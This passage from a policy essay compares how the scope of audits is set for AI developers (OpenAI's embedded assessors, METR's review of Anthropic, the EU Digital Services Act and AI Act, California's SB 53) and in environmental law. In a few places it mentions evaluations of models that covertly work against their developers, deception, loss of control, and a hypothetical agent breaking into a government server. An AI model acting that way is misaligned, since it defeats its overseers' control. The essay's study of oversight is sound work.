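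METR also compared the public risk report with the private one. The public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

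The public sentence was literally true, like the scope statement on Brindle's certificate, but it left readers with a more reassuring picture than the company's own staff had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No one could have found this by testing the public chatbot, so deeper access clearly improved the audit.

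**OpenAI.** In September 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table draws on those organizations' own announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work.

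| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
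| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |

The assessors have some freedom within subjects that OpenAI agreed to. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment and controls the rest of its report. It will publish which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted version of the report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar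 right to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program's four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

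Even with full access from OpenAI, all four organizations would still be studying whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. Outside researchers recommend a similar focus. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, proposes starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and model alignment.

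This scope is well suited to preventing another Medicare breach, which is a third-party harm. It does not cover an employer who uses a well-behaved model to reject good applicants, or a campaign consultant who uses one to mislead voters. Transluce's work on manipulation could overlap with the second case, but OpenAI's alignment tests cover models acting against their developers' intentions, and the consultant's model would be following instructions.

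### The developers' case for short lists

OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is sensible, because a team that can study three dangers thoroughly should probably choose pandemics over student plagiarism. A framework with forty categories might also lead to superficial testing of each.

A very high threshold excludes many harms that are small individually but large in total. Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. Even if every image harmed a real woman and did $10,000 of damage, the total would be $18 billion, far below OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions". If ten developers each caused $50 billion of harm in some other way, the total of $500 billion would meet the threshold, but no single developer would have a reason to track the harm.

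The second argument is that a company can't set a threshold for something it can't test. This argument is stronger for a vague harm such as loss of trust in the news than for manipulation, for which Google DeepMind wrote a threshold five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic recognized the risk from highly persuasive models but considered it too poorly understood for a commitment. The three companies had similar technology and access to the same research, so the science alone doesn't explain their different decisions.

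Developers also point out that other teams and policies deal with the harms they leave off the list. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms that don't meet its bar for inclusion. Its investigators do look for influence operations. A content policy may suit fake nudes better than a capability threshold, because almost any good image generator can make them and it is more useful to ask how often it does.

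But the two kinds of protection lead to different responses when something goes wrong. If a model crosses the cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI has committed to a written report, a review and a possible delay. The framework contains no such commitment for a model that becomes much better at misleading voters. Policies can also fail without anyone checking them. xAI already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people when Grok began posting sexualized pictures of women.

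## Laws that decide which harms must be assessed

A legislature can list the harms that companies must assess instead of letting them choose. The European Union did this for large online platforms in 2022 and for the largest AI models in 2024. California and New York have since passed laws with much shorter lists. The EU's platform law has the longest record, including several rounds of published audits, so it offers the best evidence of what companies and auditors do when the law decides which harms must be assessed.

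### The risks in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of these companies to assess the systemic risks that stem from its service "and its related systems", or from the way people use the service. The company must repeat the assessment every year, and must also carry one out before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarizes what the assessment has to include:

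- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on human rights
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

The list covers harm to people whether or not they use the service. If someone posts a fake nude of a woman on a social network, the network has to consider that harm under illegal content and again under gender-based violence, even if she has never had an account. The Act's "systemic risk" is broader than systemic harm as used so far, because it includes harm to identifiable people. But the list has no entry for lost jobs or for electricity or water use.

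Under Article 35, the company must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has met this and its other duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for a breach.

### Benchmarks that the auditee writes

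The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) rules out several ways of narrowing an audit. The audit must cover every duty that applies to the company, and each audit period must begin when the last one ended. The company must give the auditor access to data, staff and test systems, and may not influence the choice of methods. Their contract must list every duty the auditor will check, and it must be attached to the audit report. A platform therefore can't confine its auditor to the documents for one product, as HireVue did.

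However, the same rules give the company a lot of influence over the audit criteria, because auditors should base them on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets its benchmark but the auditor has doubts about the benchmark, the conclusion is "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

Suppose a platform gives itself 72 hours to remove a fake nude and meets that deadline 99 percent of the time. If most of the picture's viewers see it on the first evening, the platform can pass its audit without protecting the victim.

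In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) argues that auditors should use a company's benchmarks only as measurements and decide for themselves what the law requires. Otherwise, they end up checking whether the company complies with its own reading of the law. When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook had, for example, defined a "timely" response to certain user complaints as one within 72 hours. Holznagel found no place in the audit where EY called any of Meta's definitions insufficient.

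### What the first audits concluded

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all nineteen audits from the first round, which companies published in late 2024. Most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were "positive" or "positive with comments", and only X received negative ones. Auditors declined to give an opinion on these articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

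Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reports that every company except Wikipedia received a negative overall result. Both accounts can be true, because a company failed overall if it breached any mandatory provision. A platform could pass on risk assessment but fail overall because of, for example, a badly designed complaints form.

The positive conclusions were mostly about procedure. According to Albert, auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new feature before launch, but did not say whether the platform should have assessed any particular feature. Holznagel found that EY had inspected the scores YouTube gave to the probability and severity of each risk, but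 saw no sign that EY had made its own estimate.

EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in some of their reports that they gave no opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms. This is a serious omission, because recommendation algorithms determine which videos millions of people see next. The auditors had some excuse, because the duties were new and nobody had settled how much risk from a recommendation algorithm is too much. But a positive conclusion without an opinion on the algorithms gives little reason to believe that the platform had found its worst risks.

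Auditors had trouble even with more concrete duties. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the audits of nineteen services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency.

### Why some auditors gave no opinion

EY left fourteen provisions out of its conclusions on Facebook, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. KPMG left out six for TikTok. In both cases, the Commission was investigating the company. EY reasoned that it could not reach a conclusion because the Commission might hold important evidence that EY hadn't seen.

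The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms, had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and notes that EY reported full cooperation from Facebook. In these cases, the auditor narrowed a mandated scope without a request from the auditee. The practice also removes duties from the audit just when a regulator has grounds to suspect a breach.

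X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave conclusions despite an open investigation. Its *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) faulted X for not properly assessing how its content recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. According to Albert, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but could not produce it. X then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might disagree with them, and hired another firm, BDO. In the *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025), BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

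The Act allows a company to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require periodic changes to protect independence. The timing of X's change looks bad, but one case cannot show that platforms usually replace a critical auditor. Pornhub is an example to the contrary. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children in 2026, for the second year in a row. Pornhub had argued that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected the argument itself, going further than most auditors did in the first round.

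### How X left out Grok

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of three annual risk reports from X mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X had put the chatbot inside its social network, where users made the sexualized pictures of women and children described earlier. Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X's service or a "related system". If X can treat Grok as a separate product, a platform could avoid much of Article 34 by giving its riskiest feature a different name.

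X also made questionable judgments about risks it did assess. Its reports on protecting minors mostly concerned children's access to the platform, but controlling access does not protect a child whose photograph an adult alters. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In 2026, X acknowledged that AI makes intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir report that it treated them mostly as material that people create elsewhere and bring to X.

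The Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok on January 26, 2026 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* adds that the Commission will check whether X carried out the required assessment before launch and submitted it. Albert recounts an earlier case under the same rule, in which TikTok withdrew a rewards program from the EU after failing to assess it before launch.

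The Grok case was still undecided on December 3, 2026. It is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 over transparency, and from the X compliance plan that the Commission approved in July 2026, covered in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only had to enforce the existing ones. A ban avoids the need to agree on how severe the risk is, but it covers only the harm it names.

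### How much of ChatGPT the Act covers

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to elections, public debate and people's well-being, whether or not its own safety framework includes them.

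OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, but people also use the chatbot without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it unsettled whether OpenAI must also assess conversations that don't involve search. They think the chat function could count as a "related system", and the Grok dispute also depends on the meaning of that phrase. If OpenAI and the Commission took a narrow view, the assessment might cover a false claim about a polling station that ChatGPT had found through search but not one it had made up.

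Vermeulen and Lemoine also think OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. A newspaper that loses readers because ChatGPT summarizes its articles is a third party, even if its journalists never use the chatbot. Approved researchers may request data from OpenAI to study such effects, so they could investigate a harm that OpenAI's own assessment leaves out. They would have to show that their research concerns systemic risks in the EU.

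### When the regulator disputes the assessment

The European Commission can object to how a company assessed a risk, even if the company identified that risk itself. It did so on December 3, 2026, over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Meta had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports, but the Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how likely or how severe the scams were. The Commission also found that millions of these ads had been shown billions of times in the EU.

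A month earlier, the Commission had made a similar preliminary finding about TikTok's "For You" feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the feed can show someone one video after another about sadness or body image, and that the Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately assess this effect. Both companies may still reply, and neither finding is final.

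These cases show that a regulator can question a company's judgment as well as its paperwork. The process is slow, since the Commission had opened the Meta proceedings in April 2024. Both cases mainly concern harm to the platforms' users, so the Grok investigation will be a better test of whether the Act protects people outside the service.

Assessing systemic harm requires combining the companies' results. The Act assigns this task to the European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, which works with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent risks across platforms. The first edition relied on data from the platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board should examine the companies' assessments critically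 and draw on independent research. If every platform underrates the same risk, a report that only combines their assessments will underrate it too.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies a separate idea of systemic risk to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
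2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the value chain, for example to the many companies that build products on the model.

The second condition is very broad, but the first excludes many ordinary harms. A developer could argue, for example, that fake nudes are not specific to the most advanced models, even if they hurt many people. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, but these do not apply yet.

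Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
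- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework three months earlier, but by signing the code, it agreed to assess a closely related risk on the code's list.

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. To decide which risks are systemic, they consider what they know about the model and similar models, and whether a potential harm would spread quickly, set off further harms or be hard to reverse. The code's examples include risks to the environment and democratic processes, so a conscientious developer would at least think about most of the systemic harms described earlier. But a developer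 could consider the electricity its data centers use, conclude that this isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and not assess it any further.

For each systemic risk it finds, the developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify these criteria and send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office therefore sees the developer's reasoning, but the public usually does not.

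The code also normally requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer may skip them for a particular risk if its model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model. It may also skip them if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception made sense in 2025, when few organizations could do this work, but developers could use it to avoid outside evaluation by setting terms that good evaluators refuse.

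By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how it will use this power. In October 2026, the AI Office published its current views on a system for scoring outside evaluators, after a July workshop with experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should have the right expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational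 influence. Such a system would make it harder to hire a friendly or incompetent evaluator, but it would not expand the list of risks the evaluator assesses.

### California's narrow definition

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from "a single incident", in which the model does at least one of the following:

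- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

The sexualized Grok pictures fall outside this definition because the harm is not property damage, it comes from many incidents, and the model did none of the listed things. They are excluded even though the damage, at the $10,000 per picture assumed earlier, would be $18 billion, or 18 times California's threshold. A slow decline in public knowledge or in trust in the news is excluded for the same reasons.

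The words "single incident" can also exclude harms of a kind the law lists. Suppose an AI agent steals $1,000 from each of two million people over a year. The total loss is $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each theft is a separate incident, far below the threshold.

SB 53 is broader than most product audits in that it covers a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but the framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess risks.

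There is a reasonable case for this narrow scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about which AI risks matter most, but almost everyone agrees that a model should not help to kill 50 people. California addresses some smaller harms in its laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots, but a developer can comply fully with SB 53 without assessing those harms.

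### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act originally set a somewhat different boundary from California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but they did not have to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days.

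In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan prepared a federal discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its thresholds and types of conduct are almost the same as California's, but it leaves out the phrase "single incident", so the two million thefts could count together. The pictures from Grok still would not count, because nothing in the draft covers a model that makes a harmful picture on request.

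Under the draft, licensed organizations would also audit developers. The auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to weigh benefits of every kind against a short list of harms. If a model cured diseases but ruined the job market for young programmers, an auditor would count the cures but not the lost jobs.

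By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three newer proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That liability would have given Services Australia a stronger claim after the Medicare breach, at least if it could sue in an American court, but it would not help a job applicant whom a model rejects as the employer intended.

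The following table applies the main laws to four harms:

| Harm | Digital Services Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users make fake nudes with a chatbot inside a very large social network | Must be assessed, though X left Grok out | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Outside the definition |
| A campaign misleads millions of voters with a chatbot | Must be assessed if the chatbot is part of a very large service | Must be assessed as harmful manipulation | Outside the definition |
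| A developer's research agent breaks into a government server | Outside, unless the agent is connected to a very large service | Must be assessed as loss of control | Only if one incident could pass the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage |
| Data centers overload a power grid | Not on the list | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Outside the definition |

### What changes when a law names the harm

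In the inequality used earlier, a mandated list raises *P*, the expected penalty for leaving a harm out, but it may do little to raise the penalty for assessing the harm badly. Suppose the invented company Brindle would have to spend $300,000 a year to audit fake nudes properly and act on the findings, and expects a $1 million fine if it omits them. It can avoid the fine by spending $20,000 on a few pages that describe the risk and rate it "low", which saves $280,000 unless a regulator or auditor challenges the rating.

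X's rating of child abuse material and the Commission's case against Meta both fit this pattern, although neither proves that the company chose a low rating to save money. The Act's broad wording makes this easier to do. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the Act's topics as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy issues, so two platforms can both assess "civic discourse" and study different things. Companies can also reorganize the list of topics. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, found that Meta had divided it into seven risks and added a category for deceptive and misleading content. The added category went beyond what the Act required, and the changes did no obvious harm, but they make Meta's results harder to compare with other platforms'.

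A mandated list is still better than none, because it creates a duty that outsiders can cite even when the company has performed it badly. Without Article 34, the Commission would have had much less reason to ask why X had not assessed Grok, and researchers could not have compared X's published reports with what happened on the platform.

More precise wording would give companies less discretion, but it can also leave harms out, as SB 53 and New York City's hiring ratios show. A law can avoid this by keeping a broad list and having a regulator write detailed guidance on each harm. The Commission issued such guidelines on protecting children in July 2025. By the next year, most companies were comparing their own child protection measures with the guidelines, and Snapchat had added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub still refused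 to check every visitor's age.

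## Environmental rules against omitting or splitting up impacts

Environmental regulators dealt with self-defined scope decades before the first chatbot audits. A manufacturer could certify its offices and leave out its dirtiest plant, which guidance in the environmental standard ISO 14001 discourages. A highway department could divide one long road into several short projects, a practice called segmentation that laws in Europe and the United States restrict. Those laws also require agencies to count some effects that arise outside the project or in combination with other projects. The American laws are now much weaker than they were in 2024.

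### Significant activities under ISO 14001

Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14001 lets a company certify only part of itself. But Annex A.4.3 of ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2015) says that scoping "should not be used to exclude activities, products, services, or facilities" with significant environmental aspects. An environmental aspect is any part of a company's work or products that interacts with the environment, such as smoke from a chimney. It is significant if it has, or could have, a significant impact on the environment.

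Under this guidance, a paint manufacturer should not certify its offices and warehouse while leaving out the plant that discharges solvent into a river.

But the guidance is not binding. ISO labels the annex "informative" and says it adds no requirements to the standard. ISO also uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Clause 4.3, which is binding, requires the company to consider its units, activities, legal obligations and ability to control or influence events. In ISO's usage, a company that "considers" something thinks about it and may then exclude it.

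There is no leading court case on Annex A.4.3. The nearest thing to a ruling comes from the U.S. TAG to ISO/TC 207, the committee that represents the US in drafting the standard and answers formal questions about what the drafters meant. In *Clarification of Intent of ISO 14001* (2022), the committee was asked whether an auditor should check that a company's environmental policy covers all its management units. It answered that the auditor looks at the units within the scope "as it has been defined by the organization". It also said that auditors check conformity only against clauses 4 to 10, which leaves out the annex. An auditor who followed these answers could not fail the paint manufacturer for ignoring Annex A.4.3.

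The answers do not bind certifiers, and some certifiers take a stricter view. *Scope in ISO 14001*, a guide from the German certifier DQS, treats it as mandatory to include activities with significant aspects. A certifier can also rely on the general rule against misleading certificates. So the guidance probably has some influence in practice, but how much depends on a certifier whom the client chooses and pays.

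The order of the steps creates another problem, because a company first sets its scope and then looks for significant aspects within it, using criteria it chooses itself. No clause requires the paint manufacturer to study the plant it left out, so the company may never establish that the plant's discharge is significant. Legal limits on the discharge would not establish this, because the American committee says a regulated aspect is not automatically significant.

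The company must at least show its scope to interested parties. A certificate that SAI Global (2020) issued to BHP's Nickel West business in Australia covers the production and packaging of three kinds of nickel product, and does not mention mining. This doesn't show that BHP hid anything, since a mine can have its own certificate. But a neighbor of a mine could see from the scope that this certificate offers little reassurance about the mine.

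### Outsourced work and the 2026 edition

Under the 2015 edition, a company cannot remove a process from its management system by outsourcing it, although the contractor itself is outside the system. The American committee gives the example of Company A, which sends metal parts to Company B for painting. Company A must determine which of Company B's tasks relate to its own environmental aspects and make sure that the people doing them know the relevant requirements. If their work can affect Company A's environmental performance, it must also ensure that they are competent.

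This applies only to work that was already in scope. ISO/TC 207/SC 1's *ISO 14001:2015 ISO/TC207/SC1が解釈を確認* (2017), a Japanese translation of interpretations that the responsible ISO subcommittee confirmed, states that the definition of outsourcing does not cover processes outside the scope the company has set. If Company A never included painting in its scope, hiring Company B to do it does not bring it into scope.

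ISO published a new edition of ISO 14001 in April 2026, and certified companies have three years to adopt it. According to ISO, the new text replaces "outsourcing" with "externally provided processes, products and services", so a company's controls now have to cover things it buys as well as work it contracts out. Clause 4.3 now also requires a company to consider its control and influence "over the life cycle of its activities, products and services", according to ALL4's *ISO 14001:2026*. When drawing its boundary, the paint manufacturer would have to consider the mine that supplies its pigment and the customers who pour leftover paint down the drain.

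SLR Consulting's *Long awaited changes to the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management systems* (2026) calls the supplier rules probably the most significant operational change. SLR sells help with the transition, so it has an incentive to overstate the change. The foreword to BSI's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the British edition, describes the revision more modestly as an update to ISO's common requirements and a clarification of key topics.

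ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026) still requires organizations only to consider the life cycle, and its Annex A is still informative, not binding. It also adds the AI standard's note limiting "organization" to the part in scope. A company can therefore still leave out a whole plant, and the studies of certified facilities described earlier don't show how often this happens.

### Splitting one project into several

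The European Union's 1985 environmental assessment directive is binding law. It requires that a project's environmental effects be assessed before an authority approves it, if those effects are likely to be significant. For many types of project, national governments may set a size below which no assessment is needed. This gives developers a reason to propose several small projects instead of one large one.

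Ireland had set environmental assessment thresholds of 50 hectares for peat extraction and 70 hectares for planting new forests. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, the European Court of Justice ruled that these thresholds broke the directive. Ireland had considered only size, although even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It had also failed to stop developers from avoiding assessment by splitting projects, and had not ensured that small projects would be assessed when their combined effects were significant. The Court noted that nobody had assessed any Irish peat extraction project, even though machines had greatly intensified small-scale extraction and the country was steadily losing valuable bogs.

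In *Commission v Spain* (C-227/01), the Court applied similar reasoning in 2004 to a 13-kilometer stretch of railway. Spain argued that the stretch was too short to count as a long-distance line. The Court replied that it was part of a line of about 250 kilometers, and that if each section were judged alone, a government could avoid the directive by building every railway in short sections.

The United States developed a similar rule under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Government-wide regulations from 1978 required agencies to assess "connected actions" in the same document. Actions were connected if one automatically triggered another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if both were parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification.

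In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had assessed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court rejected this because loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the road would not have been built for any other reason. The judges also reasoned that once the government had paid for the road, the timber sales would look worthwhile even if the road and the logging together had never justified their cost.

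### A road in three parts

Suppose a transport ministry wants a 27-kilometer road from a town to a port, and the law requires an environmental assessment for roads of at least 10 kilometers. The ministry applies to build three roads of 9 kilometers each. Each road would clear 30 hectares of the same forest, and the planning authority treats any loss below 50 hectares as minor.

| Section | Route | Forest cleared | Useful without the others? |
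|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the town to an existing highway | 30 hectares | Yes |
| 2 | From the highway to a field beside a marsh | 30 hectares | No |
| 3 | From the field to the port, across the marsh | 30 hectares | No |

If the authority looks at each section separately, it never orders an assessment, and the forest loses 90 hectares. The authority also loses the chance to compare routes. By the time the ministry applies for section 3, it has already built a road that stops in a field. Crossing the marsh is then the cheapest way to make that road useful, so even an honest assessment of section 3 would come too late to save the marsh.

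Under the EU cases, the authority would have to consider the three sections' effects together. Under the American test, sections 2 and 3 are clearly connected, but the agency could assess section 1 separately because it has "independent utility", meaning that people would use it even if nobody built the rest. The test is sensible because almost every road joins another, and an agency can't assess the entire network each time. But a ministry could add an exit to a village at the end of section 2 and argue that this section is also useful by itself.

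The American rule also covers only federal actions. In 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington considered the Flanagan South oil pipeline, which runs nearly 600 miles, mostly across private land. Federal agencies had to approve only small parts of it, such as certain river crossings. The court ruled that they did not have to assess the whole pipeline, because the rest was not federal action and so could not count as "connected".

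In Europe, the main difficulty has been getting governments to comply. Nine years after the peat ruling, the Court found that Ireland's thresholds for some farming and fish-farming projects still did not satisfy the directive.

### Effects that add up across developers

A ban on splitting projects does not help much when the parts belong to different companies, like the twelve data centers that overloaded a grid in the earlier example. To cover such cases, the law needs a duty to assess cumulative effects. The American regulations of 1978 defined these as the effects of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. They mentioned "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

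The current EU directive covers a project's effects in combination with "existing and/or approved projects". If the twelve companies apply one after another, the twelfth must count the eleven already approved, so the problem appears in its assessment. But if all twelve apply in the same week, a strict reading would let each ignore the other eleven. The American wording would have handled this case better, at least for projects that needed federal approval, because each company could foresee the others.

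Both systems have a more basic limit, because they require the authority to know about the damage before it decides but let it approve the project anyway. For example, the authority could approve the twelfth data center after reading that it will overload the grid.

### Finch and the oil under Surrey

A project's indirect effects are those it causes through a further step, often somewhere else. The most important recent British case on them concerned a company's plan to extract about 3.3 million tonnes of oil over roughly two decades at Horse Hill in Surrey. Surrey County Council initially advised the company to assess the warming effect of the oil it would produce. The company assessed only the greenhouse gases released at the site, and the council accepted this and granted permission in 2019.

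Within that boundary, the company estimated emissions of about 140,000 tonnes at the site. Burning a tonne of oil produces a little over 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning all the oil from the site would release more than 10 million tonnes. The assessment therefore covered a little over 1 percent of the total.

Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, challenged the permission, and in June 2024 the UK Supreme Court ruled in her favor by three votes to two. Everyone in the case agreed that somebody would inevitably burn any oil the company extracted. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, therefore concluded that the emissions were effects of the project, wherever the oil was burned. Refining the oil first made no difference, because it doesn't change what people do with the oil.

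Lord Sales, in dissent, thought the emissions came from other people's activities and were too remote to be effects of an oil well. He also thought a county council was the wrong body to address questions of national energy policy.

An obvious worry about the ruling is that it has no stopping point. If an oil well's assessment has to include car exhaust, perhaps a steelworks' assessment has to include the emissions of every car that contains its steel. Lord Leggatt answered that a steelmaker usually can't know what others will make from its product or how they will use it, so any estimate would be guesswork. This distinguishes steel from oil, but many products fall in between, such as jet engines, whose makers know quite well what customers will do with them.

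The ruling does not prevent a council from approving an oil well, but it has affected other projects. In September 2024, the High Court canceled the permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven in northwest England, and the company later withdrew its application. In January 2025, a Scottish court found that the government had unlawfully approved the Rosebank and Jackdaw fields in the North Sea without considering the emissions from burning their oil and gas.

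### Seven County and the railway in Utah

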